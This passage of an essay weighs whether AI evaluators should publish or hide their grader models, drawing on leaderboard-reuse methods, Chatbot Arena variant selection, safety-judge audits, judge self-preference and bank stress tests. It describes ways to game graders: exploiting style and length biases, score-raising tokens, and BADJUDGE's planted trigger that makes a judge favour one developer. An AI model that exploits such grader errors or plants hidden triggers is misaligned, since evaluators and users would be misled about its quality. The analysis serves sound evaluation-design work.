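2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point with some random noise added, return the public average.
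3. If they differ by more, return the hidden average with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

For example, a system might average 84.0 on the public questions and 83.6 on the hidden ones. The tester returns 84.0, so the developer learns only that the two averages roughly agree. If the developer then trains on the public questions, the averages might become 90.0 and 83.7. The tester returns about 83.5 and reduces the budget, and the developer learns that the improvement did not carry over to the hidden questions.

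The number of safe answers can grow exponentially with the number of hidden questions, provided that the number of deductions grows more slowly than the square of the number of hidden questions. But the constants in the proof are large. Its formula requires about seven million hidden questions to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 5 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one deduction. A tester with a few thousand questions could still use the method, but would have to rely on it working better than the proof guarantees.

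Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards, where the tester needs an accurate score only for each team's best system.

1. Score the new submission on the hidden questions.
2. If it beats the team's previous best by more than a set step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

If the step is 1 point and the previous best is 70, a submission that scores 70.6 leaves the leaderboard at 70, and one that scores 71.4 moves it to 71. The published score can rise at most about 100 times, no matter how many systems the team submits. This defeats the guessing attack, because only about seven of 1,000 random lists would set a new record, and the attacker learns almost nothing about the rest. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a version that sets the step automatically with a significance test. The leaderboard's error was no larger than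 the error expected by chance in the best of k random lists.

A team can weaken the Ladder by opening more accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant uses.

Both methods control item error but not grader error. If the tenant chatbot starts citing statutes in every reply, its score rises about equally on public and hidden questions. Thresholdout would confirm the higher public score, and the Ladder would report it as an improvement. The higher score would persist on new questions because the same grader would mark them.

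The Ladder could still slow down a search for a hidden grader's errors, because it returns only an occasional average. But if developers eventually learn what the grader overrates, the problem is harder to fix than overused test questions. A tester can replace the questions and keep roughly the same scale, but replacing the grader can change the systems' ranking as well as their scores.

### ImageNet and the lack of overfitting

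Hidden and public test sets have often stayed reliable for much longer than the worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on the Kaggle website in which 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions to predict the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 photographs, and the organisers kept another 8,400 for the final ranking. The leading systems did slightly better on those 8,400, whereas overfitting to the leaderboard would have made them do worse.

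The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the order of the classifiers barely changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been tuning their classifiers to peculiarities of the old test set, the later improvements should have shrunk on the new photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new photographs were a little harder.

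Blum and Hardt suggest one reason a test might stay reliable after so much reuse. Researchers who use a test only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. They ignore small differences in score, so they learn little about the chance quirks of the test's particular questions.

Some of this may carry over to a learned grader. A developer that uses a public grader only to confirm an improvement it made for other reasons is unlikely to find many of the grader's errors. But Recht and colleagues changed the photographs and kept the same kind of labelling, so their experiment measured item error. If the labels had a systematic bias, classifiers that had learned it would have done well on both tests. An equivalent experiment for a grader would keep the questions and have people do the grading. WMT does this every year, and in 2025 the order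 of the top systems changed considerably.

Image classification also gives developers less room for gaming. A classifier chooses one label from a fixed list, so it can't make a wrong label more persuasive. A chatbot can change an answer's length, tone, format and citations, and any of these changes may raise the grader's score without improving the answer.

Professional norms may also matter. ImageNet's validation labels were public, so researchers could have trained on them, but they regarded that as cheating. Translation teams, by contrast, openly tune their systems to public metrics. The ImageNet result is therefore reassuring about reusing a fixed set of questions, but it provides little evidence of how long a public grader would remain reliable.

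### Selecting among private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes, so it has no grader weights to publish, but companies have still been able to select models for their high scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers, several of whom work for Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so the difference was noise, but a company that could choose would have published the higher score.

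The size of the benefit is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation put it at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena, which runs the site, put it at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It also objected that the simulation's result depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

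The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that a company with many variants may pick one that voters prefer or one that got lucky. An advantage that came from luck fades as new votes arrive. If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, with margins of error like those of Cohere's copies, the luckiest would have scored about 20 points too high on average. That is less than the simulation suggested, but enough to pass several models.

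LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. This would remove most of the luck from the score, but it wouldn't change the incentive to keep trying variants. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had ignored that incentive.

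Private testing also gives companies more of the Arena's prompts. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. These prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To measure the value of this data, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on a different mixture of data. They used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and choose the better ones.

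| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers interpret this as overfitting to the Arena, since the win rate doubled and general knowledge didn't improve. But a model can get better at answering conversational prompts without learning more facts, so some of the gain may be real. LMArena replied that a result from an LLM judge doesn't show what human voters would prefer. That limitation makes the experiment more relevant to a tester deciding whether to publish a grader. The researchers more than doubled their model's scores from a closed judge by training on the right kind of data, without access to the judge's weights or training on its verdicts.

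Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to a few private variants at a time, for example three. A tester with a hidden grader would need similar rules, because a company that can submit 27 systems and publish the best one is doing best-of-N selection on whole models. That selection can favor models that benefit from the grader's errors, even if the company never sees the weights.

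## The case for publishing: inspection, replication and independence

Keeping a grader private makes it harder for developers to tune to it, but also harder for anyone else to check it or keep using it. Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, illustrates the problem. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched it in 2017 and let researchers use it for free, but kept the weights private. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. They conclude that researchers should own and govern the tools they measure with, and that outsiders should be able to audit a tool's weights, training data and labelling instructions.

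Supporters of publishing a grader's weights make three main arguments. Outsiders can look for errors in a public grader (inspection), anyone can run the same grader again years later (replication), and testers don't have to depend on a grader owned by a company they are ranking (independence).

### Inspection

The argument from inspection has three premises. Graders have errors that their owners have missed or have little reason to look for. Outsiders with the weights will find some of them. Once people know about an error, the owner can fix it or users can allow for it.

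Safety judges, which decide whether a chatbot has given a harmful answer, are an example of graders with errors their developers missed. Researchers use them to count how often attacks on chatbots succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges with public weights, whose developers had generally reported high agreement with people. The study used five attack methods to try to get four chatbots to comply with harmful requests, and collected 6,642 human ratings of the answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. One judge was right 45% of the time about one chatbot's answers to plain requests and 58% about another's.

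Changing the score at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. For one judge and one chatbot, a randomly chosen harmful answer scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Adding more judges didn't solve it either, because almost all of them made the same mistake on some types of request.

These errors changed which attack looked most effective. One method, which wasn't designed to exploit the judge, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request. It counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers, so false alarms inflate its success rate. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of any attack before the team corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward.

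The accuracy figures understate the judges' overall accuracy. To save effort, people rated only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the flagged answers determine an attack's reported success rate, so errors on them still matter when judges are used to measure attacks.

Outsiders can find errors in commercial judges without the weights. Feuer and colleagues asked four commercial judges to grade answers on five criteria as well as overall. On average, the overall grade correlated at 0.999 with the grade for style, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness. A judge may give high marks on every criterion to an answer it rates highly overall, so the correlations alone don't prove that style determined the overall grade. The researchers got better evidence by editing the answers.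 Shortening them without changing any facts lowered the score by 63%, nearly five times as much as introducing a factual error into each one.

Outsiders also found many of Perspective's faults from its scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite one team that discovered Perspective processed only the first 501 characters of a text, which the documentation didn't mention. Another found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Others found that it flagged African-American English too often, but outsiders couldn't tell whether this came from the people who labelled the training data, the instructions they followed or the texts they saw. The weights alone would probably not have shown this, which is why Hartmann and colleagues also want the training data and labelling records.

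Some discoveries do need more than scores. Researchers needed gradients to find the added tokens that raised the smaller Skywork grader's scores. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) needed a judge's probability for each token of an answer that another model had written. Commercial services rarely provide these probabilities. The paper found that judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers, which may help explain why judges favour their own families.

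However, scores revealed most of the errors described here. The weights help inspectors mainly as they help developers who tune to the grader, by making scoring free, private and unlimited. The Munich and Montreal team attacked only open chatbots, partly because companies often suspended accounts that submitted harmful requests. Anyone auditing a commercial safety judge could also have their account suspended.

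A tester can't easily solve this with a quota on verdicts. An audit like the one of the safety judges needs thousands of verdicts, and developers have used about as many to tune systems to judges. To allow audits but prevent tuning, the tester would have to decide who gets access, and it could then turn away its critics.

Openness can also make a grader look worse than its rivals. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published papers, data and its own tests for bias. A company that published nothing would have attracted less criticism, whether or not its tool was better.

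### Replication

Publishing a grader's weights can make tests easier to replicate. The owner of a rented grader can change or withdraw it, but a tester who has stored the weights can keep using the same grader as long as suitable hardware and software are available.

Perspective is a well-documented case of a grader that changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) had Perspective rescore a widely used set of prompts that it had first scored by September 2020. By February 2023, the number it rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

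The change also affected rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, ranked 37 language models by how often Perspective rated their answers as toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same answers in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. Results changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers also rescored the answers behind a recent paper on making models less toxic, which had compared its method's scores with older scores for rival methods. When they scored everything at the same time, the method looked worse against some of its rivals.

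Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since people invent new slurs and coded insults, and the later scores may well have been more accurate. But users couldn't choose a version and often didn't know that the model had changed. Jigsaw could have fixed this by keeping old versions available, without publishing their weights.

A grader's retirement is harder to deal with. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check old results, but not to score a new model's answers.

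LLM judges often have short lives too. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the shutdown dates of several models that testers have used as graders.

| Model | Use in grading | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | Supplied the answers that Arena-Hard-Auto compared others with | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | Arena-Hard-Auto's standard judge | Listed as both 26 March and 23 October 2026 |
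| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4o mini | Two of the four judges Feuer and colleagues asked for separate grades | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | HealthBench's original grader and one of WMT's five graders in 2025 | 14 January 2027 |

OpenAI gave three months' notice for the January shutdowns, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a retired model, but most researchers will no longer be able to rerun HealthBench with the grader its developers chose.

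Stored weights also let a tester work out what changed between two versions. Zhang and Yang could do this for Mistral-Small because the weights of both versions were public. The newer version gave nearly every research proposal the same score, but its comments were still specific to each one. When they asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so it still distinguished between them, but failed to turn this into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the newer version's range of scores but made no difference to the older version.

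The evidence for replication is strong, but not every hosted judge drifts. In *QuantiBias*, a Claude judge repeated 95.3% of its verdicts in the same test where a Gemini judge drifted. A private grader stored on the tester's own machines can also be just as stable as a published one, but outsiders would have to trust that nobody had changed it, and they would lose access to it if the tester closed down.

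### Independence from competing developers

Many testers use a commercial model as their judge, and the companies that sell these models often have models on the same leaderboards. The argument from independence is that judges favour answers from their own developers' models, and that testers with a public grader wouldn't have to use one sold by a company whose models they are ranking.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias on tasks where a program could check each criterion, such as "no commas". They calculated the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly marked as met. They then divided the share for the judge's own answers by the average share for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and an average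 of 2% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 3.

GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 on a programming test. It judged about 97% of the criteria correctly, so a high ratio can come from a few errors. On a test of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference and found that self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points. By this standard, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high, while two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with those of other models.

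Some apparent self-preference comes from difficulty in judging hard questions. A model that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognise a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by repeating earlier experiments with the judge's own wrong answer replaced by another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On one set of questions, a Llama judge gave its own inferior answers a 39.1% chance of winning, but only 6.8 percentage points of this remained after the comparison.

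GPT-5's ratio of 20 may partly have the same cause. GPT-5 probably fails only the harder programming problems, where its mistakes are difficult to spot, while weaker models also fail easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratio doesn't include that control. Even without favouritism, a judge that misses its own mistakes will score its own answers too high.

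Awuni and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by comparing judges instead of answers. They used four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and had a judge from each family compare answers from all four, though no judge saw its own answers. If P(j, c) is the average support that judge j gives to answers from family c, the bias of family f's judge is

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges

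Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families is simpler, but it would have made the Qwen judge look twice as biased, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four. Yi's answers were the worst, so this method would also have hidden the Yi judge's equally large bias.

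All four judges favoured their own model families, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The average, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0. Repeating the test with the same weights at a different numerical precision gave an average of 6.6, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact set-up.

Hiding the models' names does not stop a judge from favouring its own answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which compares judges on medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and showing or hiding the names changed this bias by only about 8%. Using several judges helps more. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a committee of five had less self-preference than its members, but still had some.

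This evidence shows that a grader's independence depends more on who trained it, and on what, than on whether its weights are public. Awuni and colleagues tested only judges with public weights, and all were biased. A grader fine-tuned from an open Qwen model may favour every entrant built on Qwen. Publishing the grader wouldn't remove this bias, but it would let outsiders measure it. Public graders also give testers more choice, including graders from developers with no model on the leaderboard.

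### Conflicts of interest and insiders

A private evaluator can have a stake in the results even if it doesn't build chatbots. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and has ranked their models on its own private leaderboard. Such a company has a reason to design tests that suit its customers. It may also favour them by accident, if the people who write its training data also judge the models and prefer answers like their own.

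The researchers simulated the accidental kind, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the staff of two such companies. Each model wrote answers to the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained models' answers to 805 new questions.

| Evaluator | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
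|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Bansal and Maini calculate a self-bias of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same difference of 93 votes. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of evaluator affected the result, but not how much each evaluator was biased. Claude might have been biased and GPT-4o fair, or the reverse. Because the experiment used language models in place of people, it is better evidence about AI graders than about human staff. Bansal and Maini don't show that any company has skewed its rankings, but they suggest that evaluators disclose their financial links with the developers they rank.

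Secrecy can make such conflicts worse because the owner, the staff who built the grader and perhaps some customers still know how it works. If the body that ranks tenant chatbots kept its grader private, a company that hired one of the body's former engineers might learn that citing a statute raises the score, while other companies and the tenants wouldn't know.

Supporters of publication can therefore argue that a public grader is fairer, since everyone gets the same information and uneven tuning distorts rankings most. But tuning would still be uneven, because large developers can afford more of it and some developers may choose not to do it at all. Publication replaces an advantage for insiders with a smaller advantage for whoever tunes hardest, and the overall effect depends on how many insiders there are and how much they know.

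### Kerckhoffs's principle

Computer security offers a more general argument for openness. Kerckhoffs's principle, which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for military ciphers in 1883, holds that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Cryptographers publish their designs partly for this reason, and partly so that others can find weaknesses before anyone relies on them. By analogy, a grader whose scores are reliable only while its weights are secret is a poor grader, and its owner should publish the weights and fix whatever flaws people find.

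The analogy with ciphers fails because a grader has no equivalent of a key. If an enemy steals a cipher's key, its users can choose a new one and keep using the same cipher. A grader's errors come from the same weights as its correct verdicts, so the tester can't fix the errors without putting the correct verdicts at risk. Even a retrained grader may have many of the old errors if it learned from similar data.

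Test questions are the part of a test most like a cryptographic key, because the tester can keep them secret and replace them if they leak. But replacing them doesn't correct the grader's errors.

Public attacks also help cryptographers more than they help testers. A cryptographer can usually demonstrate that a cipher is broken, and its users can then switch to a better one. But gaming a grader can look just like improvement, and a developer who discovers an error in the grader may benefit from keeping quiet. The gibberish attack is a more encouraging example, because researchers found it on a public reward model and reported it. However, everyone who had already downloaded the model still had the faulty version.

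Part of Kerckhoffs's advice still applies to private graders, because weights can leak, employees change jobs, and developers can practise on similar public graders. A tester with a private grader should therefore find out how far the grader's scores could be trusted if developers had the weights, for example by asking its own staff to attack the grader.

### Inspecting weights without understanding them

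Publishing a grader's weights makes inspection possible, but it doesn't explain the grader's verdicts. The weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can read them to learn that a grader overrates legal citations. Inspectors usually have to run the grader on many answers and compare its verdicts with human ones, and human labels are expensive. Somebody has to do this work, and it can come long after release. At least two of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had been public since 2024, but the audit appeared only in March 2026.

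A public grader can contain a deliberately planted bias. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a person who alters a small share of a judge's training data can make it favour one developer's answers whenever they contain a hidden signal. In the most severe case, the favoured model's average score rose from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5. The judge can grade other answers normally, so a tester who validated it against ordinary human ratings might not notice the bias.

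An insider could also plant such a bias in a private grader, where no outsider could look for it. Public projects have additional risks, because strangers may contribute training data and users may download an altered copy of the weights. But access to the weights can also help repair the damage. Tong and colleagues largely removed the planted bias by merging the judge's weights with another model's, which nobody can do through a scoring service. However, the merged judge is a new grader, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

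### Appointed auditors

A tester could let appointed auditors inspect its grader without publishing it, under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could receive the weights and earlier versions and request unlimited scores, so they could run nearly all the tests that publication would allow. They could also see material that a tester might not want to publish, such as personal information about the people who labelled the training data. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that publishing such information creates privacy risks.

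The main weakness of this approach is that a few auditors can't cover as much as outside researchers can. Separate teams found Perspective's problems with Hindi, German, antisemitism and reclaimed slurs, often because they already knew the language or the community. An owner choosing a small group of auditors might not have thought to include any of them. Auditors whom the owner selects and pays may also hesitate to publish bad results. Hartmann and colleagues want auditors who are independent of the people maintaining a tool, and a public record of the auditors' findings and the changes the owner makes in response.

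Giving auditors access to the weights can replace publishing them more easily when the goal is inspection than when it is replication. If the owner closes down, outsiders can reproduce old verdicts only if someone else has a copy of the grader and permission to use it.

Independence doesn't require publication. Hartmann and colleagues recommend MLCommons, a non-profit, as a model for an independent and accountable tester, yet MLCommons withholds the evaluator for its AILuminate benchmark. The MLCommons working group on AI risk includes people from industry, universities and civil society, so no single developer controls the benchmark. Outsiders still have to trust the group to find the evaluator's errors and to report those that favour its members.

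## When secrecy helps a tester: economic models and bank stress tests

A tester that keeps its grader secret gives up outside inspection in the hope of reducing gaming. Economists have worked out when this is worthwhile, and American banking regulators have argued over a real case for a decade. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) tests how large banks would fare in a severe recession. It long kept most details of its models secret so that banks couldn't arrange their investments to suit the models. In October 2025 it proposed to publish those details.

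### Testers who move first

Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for cases where the people or systems being classified can change what the classifier sees. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which the tester moves first by announcing a rule for accepting candidates. Each candidate then alters its features if it gains more from acceptance than it loses by altering them. The tester wants to accept the candidates that were good before they altered anything.

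Suppose a tester wants to certify tenant chatbots whose true quality is at least 70. A certificate is worth 10 to a company, and each point of score gained by gaming the test costs 1. If the cutoff is 70, companies with chatbots between 60 and 70 will pay to reach it. If the tester raises the cutoff to 80, only companies with chatbots at 70 or above can afford to reach it. The right chatbots are then certified, but a company whose chatbot has a true quality of exactly 70 has to spend 10 on tuning that doesn't improve it.

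*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) counts that waste as a cost and shows that the most efficient rule then involves chance. For example, the probability of a certificate could rise steadily from zero at a score of 60 to 100% at 80. Gaining one more point costs a company 1 but raises the probability by 5 percentage points, which is worth only 0.5, so no company tunes. But the tester accepts some wrong verdicts. A chatbot that scores 65 has a 25% chance of getting a certificate it doesn't deserve.

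Every company knows the odds, so this rule isn't secret, but the tester has to stick to it. Once companies stop tuning, a plain cutoff at 70 would give better verdicts, but if they expect the tester to switch to it, they will start tuning again. The rule also works only if tuning is expensive. If a point cost 0.1 instead of 1, the probability could rise by only 1 percentage point per point of score, and the certificate would reveal very little about quality. Choosing the best of sixteen answers takes little compute, so randomness alone is unlikely to protect an AI grader.

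A tester can also publish its criteria but hide how much each one counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, study a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier, while the employer doesn't. Suppose a company has ten weeks to improve its chatbot, and each week adds one point to either accuracy or clarity. The tester will count only one of them. If the company knows which one, it will spend all ten weeks on it. If the tester chooses by coin toss, spending all ten weeks on accuracy scores either 10 or 0, while splitting the time equally scores 5 for certain.

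Both plans average 5 points, so only a company that dislikes risk has a reason to split its time. If accuracy were slightly easier to improve, a company that didn't mind risk would work on nothing else. Hiding the weighting therefore works best when test takers dislike risk, neither task is much easier than the other, and the tester needs both done well. But hiding it exposes test takers to more risk for the same effort. A fixed weighting is also hard to hide for long, because a company that can estimate its own accuracy and clarity could work out the weights from a few total scores.

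### A regulator, a bank and a hidden estimate

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines whether a regulator should reveal its model to the banks it tests. In the paper's theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, such as a new kind of loan. The bank knows ω, the value of the risky asset in a crisis. The regulator has only its model's estimate, s, which tends to be higher when ω is higher but contains errors.

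The regulator announces a pass mark in advance, and the bank then invests. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the bank chooses the safe asset, it always passes, and both the bank and society gain 0.
- If it chooses the risky asset and s reaches the pass mark, the bank gains u(ω) and society gains v(ω).
- If it chooses the risky asset and s is too low, the regulator makes it switch to the safe one. The bank loses c and society gains 0.

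Both u and v rise with ω. The bank never loses from a risky asset that passes, so u is never negative. But society bears part of the damage if the bank gets into trouble, so v is negative when ω is low. The cost c might be a fall in the bank's share price or harm to its managers' reputations.

If the bank thinks it has a probability p of passing, it chooses the risky asset when

p × u(ω) ≥ (1 − p) × c

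If the regulator reveals its estimate, p is either 1 or 0. The bank then buys every risky asset that will pass, including those it knows to be bad, which is how gaming arises in this theory. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, p depends on what the bank knows about the asset. A bank that knows the asset is bad expects the model to give it a low estimate, so it doesn't buy it. But a bank that knows the asset is good may not buy it either, because the model's estimate might be too low.

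### A numerical case

In an invented example, 300 banks are each considering one risky loan, and 100 of the loans are bad, 100 fair and 100 good. The regulator's model gives each loan a low, medium or high estimate. A strict test passes only high estimates, and an easy test also passes medium ones.

| | Bad loan | Fair loan | Good loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the bank if the loan passes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
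| Gain to society if the loan passes | −4 | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of passing the strict test | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of passing the easy test | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Suppose failing costs a bank 2. If the regulator publishes the estimates and sets a strict test, the banks make every loan that passes: 10 bad, 30 fair and 60 good. Society gains −40 + 60 + 240 = 260.

If the regulator keeps the estimates secret, a bank with a fair loan compares an expected gain of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 with an expected loss of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and doesn't make the loan. Only the banks with good loans take the risk, and society gains 240. Secrecy prevents ten bad loans and thirty useful ones, so the regulator would do slightly better by publishing.

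Now the regulator switches to the easy test and keeps the estimates secret. A fair loan has an expected gain of 1.4 and an expected loss of 0.6, so the banks make fair loans again. A bad loan has an expected gain of 0.4 and an expected loss of 1.2, so they still avoid bad loans. The regulator passes 70 fair loans and 90 good ones, and society gains 500. With published estimates, society gains only 340 from the easy test, because 40 bad loans go through.

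Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. Secrecy discourages bad investments but also some good ones, which the regulator can bring back by making the test easier.

The easy test still fails 30 fair loans and 10 good ones. Since no bank has applied with a bad loan, the regulator knows every loan it fails would have benefited society. But if it passed every loan, banks would have no reason to avoid bad ones. Leitner and Williams find that secrecy remains better than full disclosure even if the regulator can't commit in advance to failing such loans.

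### When partial disclosure is better

Secrecy is less effective if failing the test costs banks little. Suppose it costs only 0.6. Under the easy test with secret estimates, a bad loan has an expected gain of 0.40 and an expected loss of 0.36, so the banks make bad loans again and society gains 340, the same as with published estimates. A strict secret test deters the bad loans, but it also fails so many good ones that society gains only 300.

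The regulator can do better by promising to tell a bank whenever its loan has a high estimate, and otherwise saying nothing. A bank that hears nothing knows its loan's estimate is low or middling. The chance that a bad loan passes the easy test then falls from 40% to 33%, which is just low enough to stop the bank from making the loan. Fair and good loans remain worth the risk. Ten bad loans still go ahead because their banks know they have high estimates, but society gains 460.

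| Policy | Failing costs 2 | Failing costs 0.6 | Failing costs half the banks 0 and half 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test, estimates published | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Strict test, estimates secret | 240 | 300 | 130 |
| Easy test, estimates published | 340 | 340 | 340 |
| Easy test, estimates secret | 500 | 340 | 170 |
| Easy test, only high estimates revealed | 460 | 460 | 300 |

Leitner and Williams find that partial disclosure can be best when banks are eager to take risks, when they lose little by failing, or when a capital shortage does society little harm. Partial disclosure requires a regulator that keeps its promise, because one that could quietly break it would prefer never to announce a high estimate.

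The last column shows why one test may not suit every bank. Half the banks have nothing to lose by failing, so under secrecy they try every loan. The other half fear failure so much that they won't risk even a good loan on the easy test. An easier test encourages the reckless banks, and a stricter one deters the cautious banks even more. Publishing the estimates is then the best of the five policies. Leitner and Williams prove a similar result for banks that differ enough from one another, provided the published test is valuable enough.

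A more accurate model strengthens the case for secrecy, because banks with good loans can be more confident of passing. It also strengthens the case for disclosure, because the regulator depends less on what the banks know.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

The American government first used stress tests in 2009 to restore confidence in the banks, as Michael Barr, a Fed governor who was then at the Treasury, recalls in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). The Fed now uses the results to set each large bank's stress capital buffer, an extra amount of capital the bank is expected to hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. It is expensive for a bank, so the bank has reason to prefer investments whose risks the Fed's models underestimate.

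Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in September 2016, "Full disclosure would permit firms to game the system." He expected banks to take risks that the models measured badly. In his departing speech in April 2017, he argued that if the Fed published its models, it would have to raise capital requirements materially to compensate for gaming. Leitner and Williams think his argument is only partly right, because a secret test sometimes needs a higher pass mark than a public one to discourage banks that don't fear failure.

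In 2019 the Fed began to release more information about some of its equations and to show how its models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams suggest that even this could lead banks to crowd into investments resembling the examples, because they can predict how the test will treat those investments.

Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still fail unexpectedly. They also argued that federal law requires the Fed to invite public comment on its scenarios and models, a position that SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, takes in *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*. The Bank Policy Institute and other groups sued the Fed in December 2024.

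In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its stress-test models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for them (FindKnowDo, *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that the existing tests had little transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal. She was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to start the changes, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), which is published by one of the groups that had sued.

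### Barr's dissent

Barr was the only governor to vote against the proposal. In his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he predicted that banks would shift towards assets whose risks the published models underestimate. They might also temporarily make themselves look safer, for example with hedges (investments that offset losses) that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis. If many banks favoured the same assets, the whole system would become more fragile.

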